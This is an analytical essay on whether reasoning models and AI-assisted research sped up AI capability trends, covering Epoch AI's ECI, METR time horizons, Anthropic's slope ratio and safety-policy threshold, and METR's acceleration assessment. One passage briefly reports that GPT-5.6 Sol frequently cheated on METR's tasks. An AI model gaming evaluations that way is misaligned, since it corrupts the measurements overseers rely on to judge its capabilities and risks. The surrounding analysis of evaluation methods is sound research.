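A break date is an indirect way to test whether reasoning models sped up progress. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best-fitting break in the ECI fell in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. An analyst can instead put the proposed cause into the equation, with one trend for reasoning models and another for the rest:

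y = a + b·t + R·[d + c·(t − T)]

Here y is the capability score, t is the release date, and R is 1 for reasoning models and 0 for others. Non-reasoning models improve at rate b and reasoning models at rate b + c. The gap between the two lines at time T is d. T only sets where the gap is measured, so changing T changes d but not the fit.

Developers kept releasing non-reasoning models for some time after September 2024. In principle, those models show how fast AI would have improved without reasoning training.

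### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures. The curves were a straight line, the split by model type, a line with at most one bend, and five smooth curves that accelerate at different rates. The fastest of these, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

| Measure | Material | End of first training window |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | June 2024 |
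| METR's time horizon, in logarithms | Mostly software tasks | January 2024 |
| Mathematics index | Competition and research-level problems | September 2024 |
| WeirdML index | Unusual machine-learning tasks | January 2025 |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the scores in the first window, used it to predict later scores, then added one more observation to the window and repeated this. It measured the prediction errors over several periods, from the next data point to a full year. It chose six months as the main period in advance, which prevented it from picking whichever period favoured a particular curve.

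Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways and reached the same broad conclusions with each. One version kept only record-setting models, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records to daily values, partly so that a run of frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

The split predicted best on the first three measures. Reasoning models started with higher scores, which then grew two to three times as fast. On any single measure, though, several of the smooth curves also predicted well, so the growth rate is uncertain.

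Predicting unseen scores is a harder test than fitting old ones, and it penalizes a needlessly flexible curve. But the split used information that the other curves did not. Using it to predict a future score requires knowing whether the model will be a reasoning model, which a forecaster in mid-2024 could not have known. Fitting a second line also requires at least two reasoning models, so the split's advantage must come from forecasts made after those existed.

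For record-setting models on the ECI, splitting by type is effectively the same as splitting by date. Non-reasoning models set every record before 12 September 2024, and reasoning models set every record from that day on. R therefore changes from 0 to 1 on the day OpenAI released o1-preview, and the equation describes an ordinary break with a jump on that date. The two splits differ only if the analyst includes models that did not set overall records.

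Another problem with the time horizon is that the two types of model mostly fall on different parts of its scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best non-reasoning models went from about 5 minutes to 30 between March 2023 and October 2024, almost entirely within the easy range, while most of the later gains by reasoning models came above it. Correcting the scale would flatten the non-reasoning trend and increase the contrast between the types. It would also weaken the evidence for a bend in spring 2024, since part of the rapid rise that followed was in the easy range.

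### WeirdML and other control series

A control series is a comparable series that the proposed cause should leave unchanged. If reasoning training caused the acceleration, a control should show no break in 2024. WeirdML is a possible control because Epoch AI found no acceleration in its scores, which a single straight line predicted best. On WeirdML, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions.

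That explanation came after the result. Someone who had not seen the scores might have expected reasoning models to do better on WeirdML, since they can think at length before each attempt. Epoch AI also warned that it might have missed a break because the series was short. The first training window closed in January 2025, when o1 was already out, so the comparison never tested whether a trend fitted only to data from before reasoning models would predict the scores that came after their release.

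The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This makes reinforcement learning easier to apply, and Epoch AI cautioned that progress in other skills may not have sped up. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers capabilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update included tasks requiring judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. This shows that models are weak at such work in late 2026, but a control series would need scores from before and after September 2024.

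Pretraining loss is a better control. It measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so it does not depend on that later stage (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI has published the loss of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to the logarithm of perplexity, a common way of expressing this loss. The fitted break was in February 2026, not 2024. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break, and about seven times as fast afterwards.

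If base models improved steadily through 2024, whatever sped up progress on the benchmarks probably happened after pretraining. It could have been reinforcement learning, but it could also have been other improvements in later training or in how developers run the models. The evidence comes from one company and one kind of text, and 13 models over four years could be too few to show a small bend in the trend. Equal reductions in loss also don't necessarily bring equal gains in ability.

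### Fourteen points a year against six

Epoch AI updated the ECI comparison in September 2026, this time drawing a separate line through the record-setting models of each type. The ECI rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was about 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, or roughly nine months of growth at the slower rate.

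Epoch AI counted every model up to and including GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, as non-reasoning, except for seven named reasoning models. It counted every model after GPT-4.5 as reasoning.

The two types therefore overlap for only five and a half months. In that time non-reasoning models set five records within their group, and reasoning models set two. The comparison is mostly of non-reasoning models from 2023 and 2024 with reasoning models from 2025 and 2026. If larger budgets or better data also sped up progress in 2025, the reasoning line includes their effect.

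The rule also cuts off the non-reasoning series early. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and a separate "Thinking" version four months later. The first Kimi K2 scored 140.6, three points more than GPT-4.5, so it would have set a new record for non-reasoning models. But under the rule it counts as a reasoning model, and it scored well below the record for those, so it had no effect on either trend line.

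Extending the non-reasoning series much further would not solve the problem, because once developers put their best work into reasoning models, the other models no longer show what the same effort would have achieved without reasoning. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant, a version of GPT-5.5 for quick answers, scored 15 points lower than GPT-5.5, and the gap may reflect differences in size and purpose as well as training.

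### Non-reasoning models also sped up

The 6 points a year for non-reasoning models is an average of two very different periods. Taking the scores in Epoch AI's table and dividing the change by the time between releases gives these rates:

| Non-reasoning record-setters | ECI at start and end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 126.19, 127.61 | 1.3 |
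| GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 127.61, 137.63 | 11.3 |

A line fitted to all eight record-setters in the second period gives almost the same rate, 10.7 points a year. Adding Kimi K2 and measuring from GPT-4 Turbo to July 2025 gives 10.3.

The acceleration in 2024 is therefore visible without any reasoning models. After April 2024, reasoning models gained 14 points a year and non-reasoning models gained about 11, rather than 6. This lowers the estimate of how much reasoning training contributed. If non-reasoning models had continued along Epoch AI's line, their best score would have reached about 144 by June 2026, about 19 points below the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored that month. At 11 points a year from GPT-4.5, it would have reached about 152, which reduces the difference credited to reasoning to about 11 points.

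The scores' 90% intervals are wide, at 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4, 123.0 to 128.8 for GPT-4 Turbo and 134.9 to 139.4 for GPT-4.5. This uncertainty does not easily explain the bend, though. A straight line from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would pass through 132.5 in April 2024, well above GPT-4 Turbo's interval. If GPT-4's true score were at the bottom of its interval, the early rate would be 6.4 points a year, still much less than 11. However, all the scores come from a single calculation, so their errors are not independent.

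The larger uncertainty is whether the slow period was only a pause while GPT-4 held its long lead. If so, 11 points a year could be a return to the normal rate, which would not need to be explained by reasoning models or anything else in spring 2024.

Non-reasoning models may also have improved by training on reasoning models' worked solutions. DeepSeek has said that it trained DeepSeek-V3 this way, using an early version of its reasoning model R1. This could account for some of the growth after September 2024. It is less likely to explain the earlier growth, although a laboratory could have used its own unreleased reasoning models. That earlier growth ran at about 12 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a period of only ten weeks.

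The labels may also not match the cause. A commenter in the forum discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet may already have received a kind of reinforcement learning that does not produce long written reasoning. If so, the split puts a model affected by the proposed cause in the comparison group, and reinforcement learning could explain the faster growth of both types.

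### One base model with and without reasoning training

Comparing two versions of the same base model avoids most differences in date, size and pretraining. Epoch AI's table contains four close pairs:

| Models | Ordinary version | Reasoning version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 133.1 (December 2024) | 139.7 (January 2025) | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 135.2 (December 2024) | 136.2 (January 2025) | 1.0 |
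| Qwen3-235B | 139.0 (July 2025) | 144.8 (July 2025) | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 140.6 (July 2025) | 146.1 (November 2025) | 5.5 |

In three of the pairs, the reasoning version scores about six points higher, and the 90% intervals of the two versions do not overlap. The gain for Gemini is much smaller and well within the margin of error. These comparisons are good evidence that reasoning training raises the ECI, and they do not depend on a break date.

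These pairs give less support to a lasting change in slope. If the two types improved at 14 and 6 points a year, the gap between them should have widened from about 7 points in January 2025 to 11 in July and 14 in November, but it did not widen among these pairs. A level shift of about six points, with both types then improving at similar rates, fits the pairs better.

Four pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion. Three come from Chinese companies, which may have spent less on reinforcement learning than OpenAI did. The ordinary versions may also have learned from reasoning models, which would keep the gap small even if reasoning training was becoming more effective.

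Comparing laboratories raises a similar puzzle. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out that OpenAI's best ECI scores began rising faster in 2024, but Anthropic's did not. The growth rate of Anthropic's scores roughly doubled only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggested that large-scale reinforcement learning had the same effect at both laboratories but reached Anthropic later.

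Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. In Epoch AI's table, the company's best score rose by about 11 points a year both in the 15 months before October 2024 and in the nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the four months between, it rose by 7.5 points, about twice that rate. So Anthropic's first reasoning model also brought a jump without an immediate change in slope. If reinforcement learning caused the later acceleration, the increase in its scale was probably what mattered, and the release date of a company's first reasoning model does not show when that increase happened.

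### The growth of reinforcement learning compute

A developer that starts with a small reinforcement learning stage can expand that stage much faster than its total computing budget. This could explain a period of rapid progress, but few figures are public. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 GPU-hours to turn its base model into R1, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million it had used to train DeepSeek-V3. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, it reported that all training after pretraining used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI said it used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, which came out four months earlier.

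A forum comment, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, argued that reinforcement learning compute had almost caught up with pretraining compute in Grok 4, and possibly in GPT-5, both released in summer 2025. These figures and estimates cover only a few models, use different definitions, and include almost nothing for 2026. They show that reinforcement learning compute grew quickly, but not whether its growth changed when the capability trend did.

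Capabilities improved less than some observers expected. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced any very large jumps. He estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically, which made progress about 50% faster than the historical rate.

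The mechanism also implies that the effect should fade. Reinforcement learning can grow from 5% of pretraining compute to 50% without much change in total compute, but another tenfold increase would require several times as much compute overall. According to the comment on Grok 4 and GPT-5, the whole effect might be a one-time gain that moves the long-run trend forward by less than a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7 would make time horizons about ten times longer than under the old trend, and that growth would then probably return to its old rate in 2026 or 2027.

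That slowdown had not appeared on the ECI by June 2026. The last three reasoning records in Epoch AI's table, from March to June, are all slightly above the fitted line. Pretraining had sped up by then, at least at OpenAI, which may have hidden a smaller contribution from reinforcement learning.

### A forecast that progress would level off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used the same causal story to argue that AI capabilities might soon stop improving. They divided the time horizon h into two parts:

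h = γ₁ · B(t) · [1 + γ₂ · G(t) · R]

B is the ability of the base model, G is the contribution of reasoning, and R is again 1 for reasoning models. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale. B and G each follow an S-shaped curve, which rises almost exponentially at first, slows after its midpoint (the inflection), and then levels off. In this account, base models were slowing down when reasoning arrived, and reasoning kept the overall trend rising. Without another breakthrough, progress would end when reasoning levels off too.

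They fitted the model to METR's results for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The estimated inflection point was 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. They also fitted a single S-shaped curve to the time horizons, with an inflection point on 6 June 2025. They presented levelling off as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a firm forecast.

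The single curve had an average squared error of 27, against 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential trend. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison is not rigorous, because they fitted the models in different ways and with different numbers of parameters. METR's trend minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas these scores measure errors in the horizon itself. So a 10% error for GPT-5 counts far more than a tenfold error for GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds.

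The estimate for base models also rests on very little data. Only one of the 15 models released after o1-preview was a non-reasoning model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no non-reasoning models came after the supposed inflection in November. The inflection date therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. Other evidence does not suggest that base models levelled off. The ECI of non-reasoning models kept rising through early 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining loss kept falling.

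Later measurements count strongly against the single curve. This kind of S-shaped curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection, which was in June 2025. METR had measured a horizon of 137 minutes for GPT-5, released two months later, in August. The curve's value in June was therefore at most about two hours, and its ceiling at most about four hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. METR had added Opus 4.5 to its results in December, seven weeks before the date on the preprint.

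The comparison should allow for METR's change of tasks in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about six hours, which is half the estimate for Opus 4.6 but just inside that estimate's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) later estimated 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, when it counted the model's frequent cheating as failure. Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, and METR considered neither figure robust.

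Errors in the human completion times are unlikely to explain the curve's mismatch with the later measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But an error that affected all tasks equally would change the ceiling and the later measurements by the same factor. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

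The two-part model is harder to test. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026, so results from the first half of the year cannot distinguish them. Its ceiling is less than four times its value at the June 2026 inflection, because the reasoning part can at most double from there and the base part has already passed its midpoint. Testing it therefore requires later models and longer tasks than those in METR's earlier set, which is unreliable above 16 hours. METR's November update added such tasks, and Newsroom America reports that growth on automatically checkable work was still exponential. This is evidence against an imminent plateau, but it covers only the first few months after the forecasts diverge.

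METR gives a more general reason not to fit an S-shaped curve. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. The difficulty is visible in the estimates by Ge and colleagues, who used the same 15 models but put the single curve's inflection point in June 2025 and reasoning's a year later.

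## Claude Mythos Preview and breaks placed at a single model

Analysts found the breaks of 2012, 2015 and 2024 using months or years of later data, but Anthropic reported one almost as it happened. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public. The model's system card, which reports the developer's tests, included a new measure of whether Anthropic's progress had sped up.

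### The slope ratio

Anthropic made its own version of Epoch AI's public index, the ECI, and called it the AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few benchmarks and models link the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI scores are not comparable with ECI scores.

For the trend, Anthropic took each of its models at its best setting and kept only those that beat every earlier one. It then split the series at a chosen model and compared the two parts:

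slope ratio = slope after the chosen model ÷ slope before it

A ratio of 1 means no change. Anthropic tried each of the last three models before Mythos Preview as the dividing point and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The blog Forecasting AI Futures, in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, lists the slopes behind two of them:

| Split at | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
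|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope is almost the same in both rows, so nearly all of the difference comes from the later one.

The two ratios fall on either side of 2, which is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with the increase plausibly caused by AI. In April, the choice of dividing model alone could determine whether Anthropic met the first condition. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, mainly because staff had used it extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers.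 The company argued separately that the bend did not reflect AI doubling the rate of progress.

### Why a late split is so sensitive

A split at Opus 4.6 leaves only one later model, Mythos Preview, so the later slope is the gain between the two models divided by the time between them. Forecasting AI Futures read their scores off Anthropic's chart as about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. A gain of 8 points in 61 days is 48 points a year, or three times the earlier slope. The published slope of 67.4 points a year would need a gain of 11 points over the same period, so either those readings are inaccurate or Anthropic's fitted line started below Opus 4.6's score.

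Because the period is so short, the ratio depends as much on the launch date as on the model. The same 8 points would have given a ratio of about 2 if Anthropic had announced the model a month later, and about 6 if it had done so a month earlier.

Errors in the scores have a similar effect. If each score has a random error of 1.5 points, the slope between two models 61 days apart has a standard error of about 13 points a year, nearly as large as the earlier slope. Splitting at Opus 4.5 instead gives three models over 134 days and reduces the standard error to about 6 points a year.

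Business figures have the same weakness over short periods. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue tripled in that quarter, and it would reach 81 times its starting level after a year if it also tripled in each of the next three quarters.

Anthropic acknowledged most of this. It called the error bars on Mythos Preview's score quite large, because few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure such a strong model, and said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. This check is sensible when an analyst reruns the test at each release, since some release will eventually look unusual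 by chance.

Anthropic argued that its past trend had been steady enough for a real departure from it to be visible. This is a good reason to believe Mythos Preview was above the trend, but one model is very little evidence of the slope of any new trend. Searches for a break usually exclude splits in the first and last 15% of the record. With nine record-setting models, that rule would exclude a split with only one model after it. Anthropic itself cautioned that "we do not know if this trend will continue with future models."

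### Opus 4.7 and the possible readings of the jump

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. A line fitted to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line, which is within the normal scatter. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend.

Only models that set a record count toward the slope ratio, so Opus 4.7, which scored lower than Mythos Preview, had no effect on it. This rule is suitable for tracking how capable Anthropic's best model is at any time, but it is lopsided as a test for a break. A model that is exceptionally good for its date counts at once, while the ordinary models that follow don't count until one of them beats it. GPT-4's long lead distorted the public ECI in the same way. If Opus 4.7 had counted, a hinge placed on the old line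 at Opus 4.6 would have given a ratio of about 2.3, compared with about 3.6 for Mythos Preview alone.

Leaving out Opus 4.7 is still defensible. According to leaked information that Forecasting AI Futures cites, Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than the Opus line. If so, Opus 4.7 would reflect the performance of the smaller tier, not the larger one.

In April the jump had three possible readings. Mythos Preview could have been an outlier, with later models returning to the old line. It could have been a level shift, perhaps from the larger model size, with later models staying 5.8 points ahead. Or the slope could have changed, in which case the gap would keep growing. With one model after the break, all three fit equally well, but they make very different predictions for six months later:

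| Reading | Points above the old line, April 2026 | Points above the old line, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 5.8 | 0 |
| Level shift | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Slope change at Opus 4.5 | 5.8 | 13.7 |
| Slope change at Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 23.2 |

Forecasting AI Futures thought an outlier most likely.

Anthropic's later estimates of the speed-up were well below 4.28 and close to the ratio from the Opus 4.5 split. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in the card for one of its smaller Haiku models.

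### METR's assessment

METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measure, examined the question from inside Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing benchmark scores, training compute, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Anthropic included scores for models it had not released, but METR did not test those models itself.

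The assessment contains two estimates that are easy to confuse, both reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The first is a measurement that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The second is METR's judgment, based on all the evidence it saw, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said that 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised it. Mowshowitz writes this range as a confidence interval, but it was METR's opinion and was not calculated from a sample. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the team was not unanimous.

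The confidence interval for the 1.9 estimate understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa notes, it covers only errors in the models' scores, not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

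The unreleased models provide the main evidence against a one-off jump. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support a step at Mythos Preview with no change in the rate of progress, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. The size of the gap between the earlier and later trends supports him. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post, gives METR's later trend as 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier trend of about 15, so the lines are about 14 points apart after one year. That is close to the table's prediction for a slope change at Opus 4.5 and far from the 5.8 points expected from a pure level shift.

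A jump combined with a steeper slope is harder to rule out. When dprkay replotted METR's points, a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit them quite well. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, and dprkay thinks they are other versions of the same underlying models. If so, METR's chart has fewer independent data points than it appears to.

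Readers cannot settle these points because Anthropic heavily redacted non-public information, as it had the right to do. METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept control of its own conclusions, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Accepting the broader estimate of two therefore depends on trusting METR's judgment. The 1.9 is easier to examine, but it is fragile on the published evidence.

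### The choice of October 2025

Six months before METR used October 2025 as a break date, Anthropic had already tried a split at Opus 4.5, which it released in late November 2025. According to Brinsa, METR also dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, which would move Opus 4.5 earlier on the chart, perhaps to the break itself. nostalgebraist sees a bend in Anthropic's scores in late 2025 even on the public ECI. Because people had already noticed a bend so close to METR's date, a test for a break there should use the higher critical value for a searched date.

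The ratio also moves with the date. Suppose that scores rose by 15.3 points a year until October 2025 and by 29 points in the year after, as METR's trend implies. An analyst could extend the old line to a different break date and draw a new line from there to the same end point:

| Break placed at | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 26.3 | 1.7 |
| October 2025 | 29.0 | 1.9 |
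| January 2026 | 33.6 | 2.2 |
| April 2026 | 42.7 | 2.8 |

The ratio is much steadier than it was in April, because the segment after the break now covers a year. In April, moving the break by one model more than doubled the ratio. But even now, moving the break by three months takes the ratio across Anthropic's threshold of 2.

The start of the comparison period matters too. Brinsa reports that a slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025 may have made the later growth look more exceptional than it was. The baseline in Anthropic's policy is the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI contributed much, which guards against this problem. A later rate can be more than double the earlier average without being more than double the fastest earlier rate.

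### How much of the speed-up came from AI

In April, Anthropic gave several reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its pace. It had interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they credited human research. The models available at the time were also weaker than Mythos Preview, so if AI had caused the bend, those earlier models would have been responsible. When Anthropic checked several early reports of major research contributions by Mythos Preview, it found that the contributions were smaller than reported.

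By November METR had a different view of a later period, tentatively attributing about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. If the current pace is twice the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff disagreed on how much AI had contributed.

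The two assessments are compatible, since AI's share could have grown between April and October. But they depend on how much more productive researchers must be to double the overall pace of progress, and estimates of that differ widely. In April, Anthropic's technical staff reported being about 4 times as productive with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic calculated that this sped up overall progress by much less than 4 times, because researchers still need scarce computing power to test their ideas. It calculated that doubling the pace would require researchers to be about 40 times as productive as without AI.

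Cotra estimates that researchers' labour must grow about 10-fold for overall progress to double. She treats progress as the product of better methods and more training compute. If compute grows at its usual rate, methods must improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must grow by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. She then raises the figure to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

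Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12 times in informal polls in October. That is enough to double progress under Cotra's estimate, but far too little under Anthropic's April estimate. METR gave the polls little weight because staff had voted with emoji reactions. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's staff surveys for their small samples and framing.

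Code volume is also an uncertain measure of output. METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Under standard economic models, that increase implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output, if each line of code is worth as much as before. The true figure is lower if AI systems write longer code for the same result. Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagreed with the modelling.

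Anthropic was also more cautious in public than in private. Brinsa reports that in its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below a 2x speedup and called a higher value plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July.

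nostalgebraist's rival explanation, that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI, has one clear advantage. A single cause accounts for both companies' bends, whereas coding agents in 2024 were too weak to explain OpenAI's. Other companies could serve as a rough control series here. OpenAI's researchers also have strong coding agents, so if such agents caused Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI should speed up a second time. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 with other companies included fits nostalgebraist's account somewhat better, but it mixes companies at different stages and cannot decide the matter. METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redacted material.

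### Public models in November 2026

The METR update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers public models, whose capabilities are getting harder to measure, according to its title. According to Newsroom America, progress on tasks that a computer can check was still exponential, but models were weaker at work requiring judgment, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where they fell short of people.

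Continued exponential growth among public models is consistent with a change of slope that has already happened, and is not by itself evidence of a new break in 2026. The weaker results on judgment also limit what we can conclude from the AECI, because most of its benchmarks have clear answers. Choosing a research direction is a large part of the work that AI would have to speed up, and it has no clear answer.

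*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths predicted from ECI scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the predictions were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations suggested. These results weaken any inference from faster AECI growth to faster research, though they concern other companies' models.

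### A mechanism predicted in advance

Supporters of a 2025 break at Anthropic can cite earlier descriptions of the cause they propose, which supporters of breaks at AlexNet and AlphaGo could not. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), published in August, two months before METR's break date, noted economic models in which AI agents that automate AI research compress many years of progress into months.

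*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gave dates and speeds for this mechanism. In the scenario, AI assistants make the leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026, and by January 2027 its newest model can triple that pace. These figures cover only better methods, not growth in computing power, so they are not directly comparable with METR's estimate for overall progress. By Cotra's arithmetic, doubling overall progress through better methods alone requires improving them perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Anthropic would then have come close to the scenario's January 2027 pace in October 2026, which agrees with Mowshowitz's view that events are several months ahead of the scenario.

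Few forecasters who knew of the mechanism expected so large an effect so soon. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Anthropic had given early 2027 as its date for "powerful AI", and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%. Anthropic's date is for reaching a level of ability, so it doesn't indicate when the trend should bend before then.

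The early predictions make an AI-driven acceleration more believable than an explanation devised after seeing the chart. They also agree on the direction of the change, since nobody proposed that AI assistance would slow research down. But they don't give October 2025 as the date of the break. An analyst who took a date from *AI 2027* would have tested early 2026, and would have expected the pace to keep rising through the year instead of changing once.

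METR's own account further weakens the match. If factors other than AI caused much of the acceleration in late 2025, the predicted mechanism did not start the acceleration, which METR dates to October, but took over later as those factors faded. The AECI would then show a single bend, with no sign of when the cause changed.

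## When a causal story justifies fixing the date in advance

An event can be a believable cause of a break even if the analyst can't tell from it when the break should come, as with AI-assisted research at Anthropic in October 2025. Public health researchers face this problem whenever they study whether a new law improved people's health, usually with one country, one law and one series of hospital admissions. Their rules for using the date of the law as the break date also work well for AI trends.

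### Interrupted time series

In interrupted time series analysis, the analyst fits a trend to the data from before a known event, extends it, and checks whether the later data depart from it. *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option* (Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues, 2015) calls this method the "next best" approach when a randomised trial is impossible.

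Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, use Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which took effect on 10 January 2005, as a worked example. Their series covers 59 months, with 600 to 1,100 hospital admissions a month for heart attacks and similar emergencies. Earlier research suggested that the acute risk from passive smoking disappears soon after exposure ends, so they modelled the effect as an immediate level shift. Admissions fell by 11% (95% interval 7.5% to 13.6%). Lung cancer would have been a poor choice of outcome because it appears after a long and variable delay.

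The general model has the same form as the split by model type, but divides the data at the event's date T:

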